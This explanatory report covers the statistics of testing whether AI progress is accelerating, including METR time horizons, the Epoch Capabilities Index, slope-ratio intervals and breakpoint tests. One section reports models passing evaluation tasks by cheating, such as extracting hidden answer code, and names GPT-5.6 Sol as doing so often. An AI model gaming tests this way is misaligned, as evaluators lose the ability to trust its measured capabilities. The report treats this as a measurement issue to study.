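# Testing claims that AI progress is accelerating: confidence intervals, observation time and false alarms

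## What does it mean to say that AI is improving faster, or improving itself?

AI progress is the rise over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it by running each new model on standard tests, or benchmarks, and plotting the results against the models' release dates. The slope of that plot is the rate of progress. Several AI developers and outside evaluators now believe this rate has increased, partly because AI systems write much of their developers' code and run many of their experiments. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the recent rate was nearly twice the earlier one.

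"AI improving itself" can describe two situations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still held that view on 30 November 2026 but thought models might get there in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The other situation already exists. People direct the research, AI does a growing share of the work, and the next model may arrive sooner as a result.

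### Four claims

Public discussion tends to run together four claims that need different evidence.

- AI is improving. Newer models score higher than older ones.
- AI is improving faster than before. The current rate exceeds the rate in some earlier period, the baseline rate.
- The faster rate is lasting. Scores go on climbing at the new pace, and do not jump once and then fall back to the old one.
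- AI's own research work is the cause. At least part of the speed-up would vanish if AI had not contributed to the research. That part is the AI-attributable acceleration.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates in 2026, accepts that progress had sped up, with a yearly growth multiple about three times the earlier one. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would by then take up a sizable fraction of computing budgets, leaving less room to expand it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025 but doubts that AI assistance explains it. The training methods that had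 sped up OpenAI's models a year earlier may just have reached Anthropic late.

People who talk about AI self-improvement often also mean compounding, in which each gain in capability speeds up the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, and that model takes over still more of the work. But AI could also double the pace of research once without raising it further, so evidence that AI caused a speed-up is not by itself evidence of compounding.

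The rate matters because safety work takes time. If evaluators need three months to assess a model and the rate of progress doubles, the developer's newest systems will have moved twice as far beyond that model by the time the assessment ends. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that the pace of acceleration sets how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Developers have also begun to tie safeguards to the rate itself. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

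### Two kinds of measure

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research organisation Epoch AI; Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Testers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, so a plain average of percentages would cover different tests for different models. Those averages would not be comparable, because sixty per cent on an easy test is a weaker result than sixty per cent on a hard one.

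Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a way round this, which its researchers used to build a mathematics index on a scale comparable with the ECI. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns every question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, meaning how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It assigns every model an ability *θ*. The chance that the model answers correctly is then

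σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a question with *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. A computer searches for the whole set of abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduces the answers on record. Two models that never faced the same question can still get comparable scores, so long as other models connect their tests.

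The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The slope ratio is the rate of improvement after a chosen date, called the breakpoint, divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 2 means twice as fast. This ratio does not depend on the choice of zero point or unit.

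Index scores are also estimates. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI score of 134.3, with a lower bound of 129.9 and an upper bound of 138.7. That range is about twice as wide as the gap between this score and the June 2024 version's score of 130.

METR's 50% time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time a skilled human would need for a task. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds in roughly half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, however long the model itself runs. Measuring the horizon requires tasks long enough that models fail them, and such tasks are running short. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model of spring 2026, METR could only put the horizon at 16 hours or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities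 are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Charts of time horizons normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts. The step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. A straight line on such a chart means that the horizon grows by the same multiple each year, which is exponential growth. The rate is naturally measured in doublings per year, so steady exponential growth counts as a constant rate of progress. Progress is accelerating if the line bends upward.

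Three figures from Anthropic show that the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. In minutes, the second year's gain was some seven times the first year's, but in doublings it was smaller, 3 against about 4.5. Three readings are far too few to conclude that progress slowed, and Anthropic summarizes the longer record by saying that the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven, which is a slope ratio of 1.75.

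Comparing yearly multiples takes the same care. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, against about 3 times before 2024. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold growth is 1.6, so the slope roughly doubled. Dividing 10 by 3 would wrongly suggest that it more than tripled.

An error in one model's time horizon matters less than it may seem. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope and not to worry whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference amounts to about seven weeks of progress. This advice is less reliable when only a few recent models define the new slope, because an error in the latest one then changes the slope itself.

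### One series, four explanations

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell the possibilities apart. A developer releases a model every three months, and over many releases the index has risen 3 points each time, or 12 points a year. The latest model scores 112, and four things might happen next.

| Months after the last old model | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend: 3 points per model | 115 | 118 | 121 | 124 | 136 |
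| Step: 6 extra points once, then the old rate | 121 | 124 | 127 | 130 | 142 |
| Change of slope: 6 points per model | 118 | 124 | 130 | 136 | 160 |
| Compounding: each gain 30% larger than the last | 116 | 121 | 128 | 136 | 205 |

A step is a one-time jump in level, after which the old rate resumes. A developer might get one from a single much larger model or new training method. In the first year the last three of the four cases are close, and after twelve months the change of slope and the compounding curve give the same score. After two years all four cases are far apart.

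Real scores also scatter, because a model may suit the benchmarks in the index or its developer may have held it back for a month. The scatter that remains around a fitted line is called residual noise. If its typical size is 2 points and the first three new models score 119, 123 and 129, the steady trend misses them by 4, 5 and 8 points, which is too much to attribute to noise. The step misses by at most 2 points, the change of slope by at most 1 and the compounding curve by at most about 3, so these scores aren't enough to choose among those three curves.

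The same difficulty arises with real data. When Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to several years of scores, it found strong signs of acceleration on three of its four measures, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well and it could not settle on a precise growth rate. The recent Anthropic scores raise the question of whether progress took a single step up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would allow a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points quite well.

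### Noise, intervals and the two ways of being wrong

Suppose that the fourth new model in the invented series scores 134. A line fitted to the four new scores alone rises by 20.4 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.7. The fit leaves out the old models because a pure step would then raise the line without making it steeper. With different noise, the same developer with the same true rate would have produced a different slope. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For four models three months apart and noise of 2 points, it is 3.6 points a year.

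The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If its assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from 13.4 to 27.4 points a year, or a slope ratio of 1.1 to 2.3. The first three models alone would have given a ratio of 0.7 to 2.6, which ranges from a slowdown to well over a doubling. Both intervals treat the baseline rate as known exactly. If it were estimated from only five old models with the same noise, its uncertainty would add to that of the new slope, and even the four-model interval would include "no change".

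An analyst tests whether the data are hard to reconcile with a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless there is enough evidence against it. The usual null hypothesis here is that the rate has not changed, which means a slope ratio of 1. With the baseline known, the four-model interval excludes 1, so an analyst would reject that hypothesis and call the new rate significantly faster. The analyst could still raise a false alarm, by reporting a change when none has occurred, or make a missed detection, by failing to report a real one. When the rate has not changed, a test built on a 95% interval gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

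Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and it depends heavily on that size. In the invented series, a test with four models would detect a doubling of the rate about 92% of the time, but a 50% increase only about 39% of the time. A result of "no significant change" from such a short record is therefore weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

"Significantly faster than before" and "at least twice as fast" are different hypotheses, and data can establish the first without settling the second. Showing that the rate has risen requires a confidence interval for the slope ratio that lies entirely above 1, and showing that it has at least doubled requires one entirely above 2. The interval from 1.1 to 2.3 shows that the rate has risen, but it neither establishes nor rules out a doubling. If the developer's true slope ratio were 2.5, data from four models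 would demonstrate "more than twice" only about 39% of the time. If the true ratio were exactly 2, they would do so about once in forty attempts.

METR's result for Anthropic is similar. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a slope ratio of 1.9 on the AECI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes an unchanged rate (a ratio of 1) but is consistent with a true ratio somewhat below 2 or well above it.

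## How is the rate of progress measured, and how uncertain is it?

Estimating the rate of progress involves scoring each model and fitting a line through the scores, and both steps introduce error. An error that affects every model alike can leave the slope unchanged even if it is large, but a small error that grows from older models to newer ones can make steady progress look like a speed-up. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the main developers of its time-horizon method that many people overstate how precise the method's measurements are.

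### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's current suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. An AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

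Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned these results into a single number by fitting a curve to them:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*, and σ is the logistic function introduced above. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and *β* are those that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. To keep large task families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size.

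METR fits a single curve to a model's results on all tasks, so results at one task length can change a horizon estimate at another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model completed no tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, points this out and counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite.

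Failures on easy tasks can raise a strong model's horizon. In a March 2026 review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without easy failures to fit, the curve could fall more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of tasks. The computer picks task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then picks tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

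The choice of tasks matters much more than the luck of single attempts, because a model that passes a task once usually passes it every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would either all succeed or all fail. The actual figure is 83%. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information.

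| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

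The first four rows come from the table that METR (2026) published in January 2026 with its enlarged task suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's chart. That interval is far wider than those above it because the suite has too few tasks that this model fails. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and a curve through the 50% and 80% horizons still predicts 37% success on a 30-hour task. The curve falls to 20% only at about 120 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the suite. With so few failures to show where the curve falls, a single task can change the estimate a great deal. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

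Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Mythos Preview also has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but this offers little reassurance because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the current task suite.

### From scores to a slope

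To find the rate, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is in doublings a year. Its standard error is

SE = *s* / √Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *s* is the residual standard deviation, or typical size of the residual noise, *tᵢ* is the release date of model *i* and *t̄* is the average release date. The sum under the root grows as the dates spread out. Extra models add terms to it, but extra months enlarge every term, and they do so by the square. For *n* models at even intervals over *T* years, the root is roughly *T*√(*n*/12).

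The invented developer from the previous section, with noise of 2 points, shows the difference.

| Models | Time from first to last | Standard error, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 months | 3.6 |
| 8 | 9 months | 2.9 |
| 4 | 18 months | 1.8 |
| 8 | 21 months | 1.2 |

For a slope estimated from four models over nine months, doubling the number of models in the same period reduces the standard error by about a fifth, while spreading the same four models over eighteen months halves it. An analyst who wants a more precise estimate of a recent slope can test more of the existing models, but most of the improvement has to come from waiting.

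The first and last models also affect the fitted slope the most. In the top row of the table, a last model that scores 2 points too high adds 2.4 points a year to the slope, while the same error in one of the middle models changes it by only 0.8. These calculations assume that the analyst already knows the size of the noise. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same few points, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side with four models and 2.4 with eight, rather than two. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend fitted to 2024 and 2025 alone, because that period included only seven frontier models.

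METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days. The estimate changes with the starting date. A doubling time of 131 days is equivalent to 2.8 doublings a year, with a range from 2.3 to 3.4, so the uncertainty is about a fifth in either direction. This range is much narrower than the interval for any single model in the table above.

METR calculated this interval by resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the trend each time, rather than by using the standard-error formula. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks but treats the set of models as fixed, whereas the standard-error formula includes only the scatter of the models around the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software industry, extrapolates METR's trend and resamples the models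 10,000 times. It notes that its uncertainty bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

The two kinds of interval can be similar in size. Suppose that 11 record-setting models, the number in METR's January update, were released evenly over 32 months and typically lay half a doubling from the trend line (about 40% above it or 30% below). The formula would then give a doubling time between 114 and 153 days. A full interval would have to resample tasks and models together, and would be wider than either interval alone.

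### Errors that resampling misses

On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors affect the slope only if they differ between older and newer models.

Many errors affect all models alike because METR gives them the same tasks. Tasks that take a person equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in capability, since much of the error in each interval is common to both. Jonas Moss reanalysed the data with a Bayesian model in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and likewise found that ignoring the variation in difficulty shifts the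 level of the horizons rather than the slope. He estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, nearly the same as METR's, with a 95% range from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss considers even this range too narrow, because he had to treat the human task times as exact.

The errors do not cancel completely, though. Short tasks mostly determine the estimates for old models and long tasks those for new ones, so a suite whose long tasks are unusually easy for AI makes the trend steeper. The trend steepened in this way when METR enlarged the suite in January 2026. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the slope by 26%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but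 that interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

#### Task lengths and curve shapes

Errors in the human times also tilt the measured trend, and METR's intervals do not include them. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have human timings. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which inflates the horizons of models that can complete them. A rough correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses how uncertain the correction is and could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

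In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake that had also made the slope too steep. Its software penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve reaches 50% success at longer tasks for a strong model, which passes most of the suite, and at shorter tasks for a weak model, which fails most of it. Strong models' horizons were therefore too long and weak models' too short. The fix lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. An error of that size would add only 0.1 doublings a year to a slope of 2.8 if it built up evenly over three years, but 0.3 if it built up over one.

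The shape of the curve is a choice. METR tried several reasonable alternatives, which gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, with smaller differences for most other models. Most of the alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models, but these estimates stayed within the published intervals. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same steepness for all models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did well.

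Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty, and found it close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. It also substantially changed the horizons of several models in the 2-to-15-minute range, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. Those models date from the GPT-4 era, so the slope of a trend line that starts with them is sensitive to the choice of method. However, when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the points nearly matched METR's after a change of units.

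#### The choice of models

The usual trend line uses only models that beat every earlier score when they were released. Scores depend partly on luck, and lucky models are more likely to set records, so record scores overstate ability on average. If this excess is constant, it raises the line without changing its slope. But the excess can grow when more developers compete or measurements become noisier, which makes the line steeper.

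Suppose that two models compete for the record in one year and five in the next, that all seven are equally capable, and that each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the top score will be 1.1 points too high in the first year and 2.3 points too high in the second, which adds 1.2 points to the year's apparent progress without any gain in ability. Noise from shared tasks does not have this effect, because it raises or lowers every model's score equally.

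Epoch AI checked its trends for this problem by choosing the data in four ways. It used the record-setting models, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record, and two daily series of the best score to date. One of the daily series uses a straight line between successive records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions. This is good evidence that selection did not produce the speed-up seen in several years of data from many developers, but a slope fitted to a few of one company's recent models is less secure.

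Another selection rule has the opposite effect. Like METR, *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend fit. The rule is sensible because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but it drops a model that scores 17 hours by luck and keeps an equally capable one that scores 14. Near the top of the task suite, this flattens the trend line and could hide a real speed-up.

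#### What counts as success

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

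The lowest and highest estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at 131 days per doubling. If all models cheated equally often, the choice of rule for counting cheating would mostly move the trend line up or down. When the rule mainly affects the newest model, it changes the slope, because a single point has the most influence at the end of the line. The usual rule may underestimate what a model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

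### The model behind the capabilities index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles the item response model described above, except that it uses a model's average score on a whole benchmark and not its answers to single questions:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, and *D_b* and *α_b* are the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark *b*. The fit minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores and does not use release dates. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, to 0 and its *α* to 1.

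Ho and colleagues' data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Most models have scores mainly on benchmarks from their own period, so comparing old models with new ones depends on the models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks. To strengthen the link between old and new models, they dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark scores.

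A link between benchmarks is least reliable when the model that provides it scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose a single model connects an old benchmark, on which it scores 90%, with a new one, on which it scores 10%, and both have an *α* of 1. By the formula, the new benchmark is 4.4 units harder. If the model had scored 5% on the new benchmark, the gap would be 5.1 units, so an error of five percentage points shifts the estimated capability of every later model that depends on this link by 0.75 units. The same error around a score of 50% would shift it by 0.2 units. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. That could also inflate the estimated capabilities of the newest models, whose ratings depend heavily on those benchmarks.

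The same shortage of hard tests may explain why the intervals for individual models are lopsided. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends almost twice as far above the score as below it. For the frontier as a whole, Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The relative uncertainty, about a fifth either way, is almost the same as for METR's doubling time.

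Unlike noise in a single score, an error in a link between benchmarks shifts all later models together, which looks like a step in progress on a chart. Where new benchmarks replace old ones every year or two, the index depends on a chain of links, and their errors accumulate. The standard-error formula assumes that each model departs from the line independently of the others, so it understates the uncertainty of a slope that spans several links.

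## How can one test whether the rate has changed?

The usual test fits a line that may bend once and asks whether the bend is larger than noise would produce. The formula for such a line is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d*·max(0, *t* − *c*)

Here *y* is the index score, or the logarithm of the time horizon, *t* is the release date and *c* is the breakpoint. Before *c* the last term is zero and the line rises at the rate *b*. After *c* it rises at the rate *b* + *d*. The two pieces meet at *c*, so this piecewise linear model allows a bend (a kink) but no jump. If the rate has not changed, *d* is zero. The slope ratio is

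(*b* + *d*)/*b*

An analyst needs only *d* and its standard error to test whether the rate has changed. Testing a claim such as "nearly twice as fast" requires a confidence interval for the ratio, which is harder to calculate because both the numerator and the denominator are estimates.

### An interval for the slope ratio

Suppose an analyst estimates a baseline rate of 14 points a year, with a standard error of 1, and a recent rate of 26, with a standard error of 4, and that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The difference is 12 points a year, with a standard error of √(1² + 4²), or 4.1. The difference is therefore 2.9 times its standard error, which is significant if the analyst fixed the breakpoint in advance. The slope ratio is 26/14, or 1.86.

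The logarithmic delta method calculates a confidence interval for the ratio of the two slopes from their relative errors. These are 1/14, or 7%, for the baseline and 4/26, or 15%, for the recent slope, so the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.071² + 0.154²), or 0.17. The ratio is 1.86 and its logarithm is 0.62, so going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range from 0.29 to 0.95. Converted back from logarithms, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.33 to 2.59, which excludes an unchanged rate but not a doubling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the recent slope. Even if the baseline were known exactly, the interval would run from 1.37 to 2.51.

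Fieller's method finds a confidence interval for the ratio of the two slopes without dividing one estimate by the other. For each candidate ratio *R*, it tests whether the recent slope minus *R* times the baseline slope differs significantly from zero. The interval contains every *R* for which it does not. For a ratio of 2, the difference is 26 − 28 = −2, with a standard error of 4.5, so the interval includes 2. For a ratio of 1, the difference is 12, with a standard error of 4.1, so the interval excludes 1. The full interval is 1.27 to 2.52. A bootstrap instead recalculates the ratio from many resampled versions of the data. If both slope estimates are normally distributed, with their standard errors given above, the bootstrap gives the same interval as Fieller's method.

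The methods give different results when the baseline is poorly measured. With a baseline standard error of 8 instead of 1, the logarithmic method still gives a bounded interval, from 0.6 to 5.9. Fieller's method includes every ratio above 0.8, because the baseline slope might be close to zero. It also includes some large negative ratios, which would apply if capability was falling. The statistical guide *Ratios* (2007) explains that Fieller's limits are bounded only when the denominator differs significantly from zero. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports simulations in which delta-method intervals contained the true ratio less often than they should when the denominator was near zero, even in fairly large samples. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at smaller sample sizes. A very wide or unbounded interval means that the baseline period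 is too short to support any statement about ratios.

In a continuous broken line, the errors in the two slopes are negatively correlated because both pieces pass through the same point at the breakpoint. If noise pushes that point up, the first piece becomes steeper and the second flatter. An overestimated recent slope therefore tends to come with an underestimated baseline slope, and both errors raise the ratio. For evenly spaced models and a baseline period about three times as long as the recent one, the correlation is about −0.5. The worked example treats the slopes as independent, and including this correlation widens its interval from 1.33–2.59 to 1.26–2.75.

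Continuity also makes each slope estimate more precise, because the data from each period help to estimate the slope in the other. The difference between the slopes, however, does not necessarily become more precise. When the two periods are equally long and have the same number of evenly spaced models, the negative correlation between the slope estimates exactly cancels this gain, and the difference is as uncertain as if the analyst had fitted two separate lines.

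### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the slope ratio. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explainer summarizing Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the ratio for three possible breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
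| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later slope more than doubles when the break is at Opus 4.6, because it then depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

An analyst who tries many dates and reports the most striking one also raises too many false alarms. The Wald statistic is the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error. If the rate has not changed, the statistic at a single date fixed in advance exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. This is equivalent to the two-standard-error rule, since 3.84 is 1.96 squared. When the analyst tries many dates, the chance that the statistic exceeds 3.84 at one or more of them is higher than 5%.

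The ordinary theory cannot correct for this search, because the breakpoint has no meaning when the rate is constant. If *d* is zero, every value of *c* produces the same straight line. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the sup-Wald test for this situation ("sup" is short for "supremum", the top of a range). The analyst calculates the Wald statistic at every date except those near the two ends of the series, then compares the largest value with a higher critical value than the ordinary test uses.

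Andrews (2003) later published a corrected table of critical values. If one coefficient may change and the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% critical value is 8.68, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary test. Leaving out only 5% at each end raises it to 9.71, because searching more dates makes a large statistic more likely to occur by chance. The change from 14 to 26 points a year has a Wald statistic of 8.5, which is well above the ordinary critical value but just below 8.68.

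These critical values are only a rough guide for progress charts, because Andrews derived them for explanatory variables that do not trend, and time is a trend. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the values perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the amount of noise varies. They recommend simulating critical values for the data at hand.

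A kink also needs a smaller correction than the table implies. Moving a kink by a month barely changes the fitted line, so a search over kinks offers fewer separate chances of a false alarm than a search over jumps. Robert Davies's method accounts for this by calculating an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of the whole search from how quickly the test statistic changes as the breakpoint moves. For a kink in many evenly spaced observations with a known noise level, and the same 15% margins, the method gives a critical value of about 6.4. Using 3.84 instead would produce false alarms up to 19% of the time. With the negative correlation included, the Wald statistic in the example is 6.9, just above the critical value.

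Davies's early results assumed that the noise level was known. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended them to linear models in which the analyst has to estimate the noise level. The econometric software company Estima warns that the 1987 version of the adjustment allows for only one parameter that has no meaning under the null hypothesis. It can therefore handle one unknown breakpoint but not two.

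#### Simulating the critical value

*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) studies the broken line described above and obtains the critical value by simulation. The computer first fits a single straight line and records the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line. It multiplies each residual by a random number drawn from a bell curve to create artificial data with realistic noise and no kink. It then searches those data for the best-fitting kink, as the analyst did with the real data, and records the test statistic. The simulation is repeated thousands of times. The share of artificial statistics larger than the real one is the p-value, the probability of a result that large if there were no kink.

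Hansen applied the method to 218 years of American data to test whether economic growth slows when public debt passes some share of national income. The best-fitting kink was at a debt ratio of 44%, with a test statistic of 5.66. If he had fixed that ratio in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.02. The simulation gave 0.15, because searching noise for a kink often produces a statistic that large. Hansen called the result inconclusive, since his test would have detected a kink of the estimated size only about 70% of the time. The 90% interval for the kink's location ran from 31% to 70%, the highest ratio he had searched.

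Tests that search for the largest statistic, called supremum tests, also have much less power than tests that average the statistic over all candidate dates, according to the manual of the statistics package Stata. An averaged test is useful for deciding whether any change occurred, but it does not identify a date.

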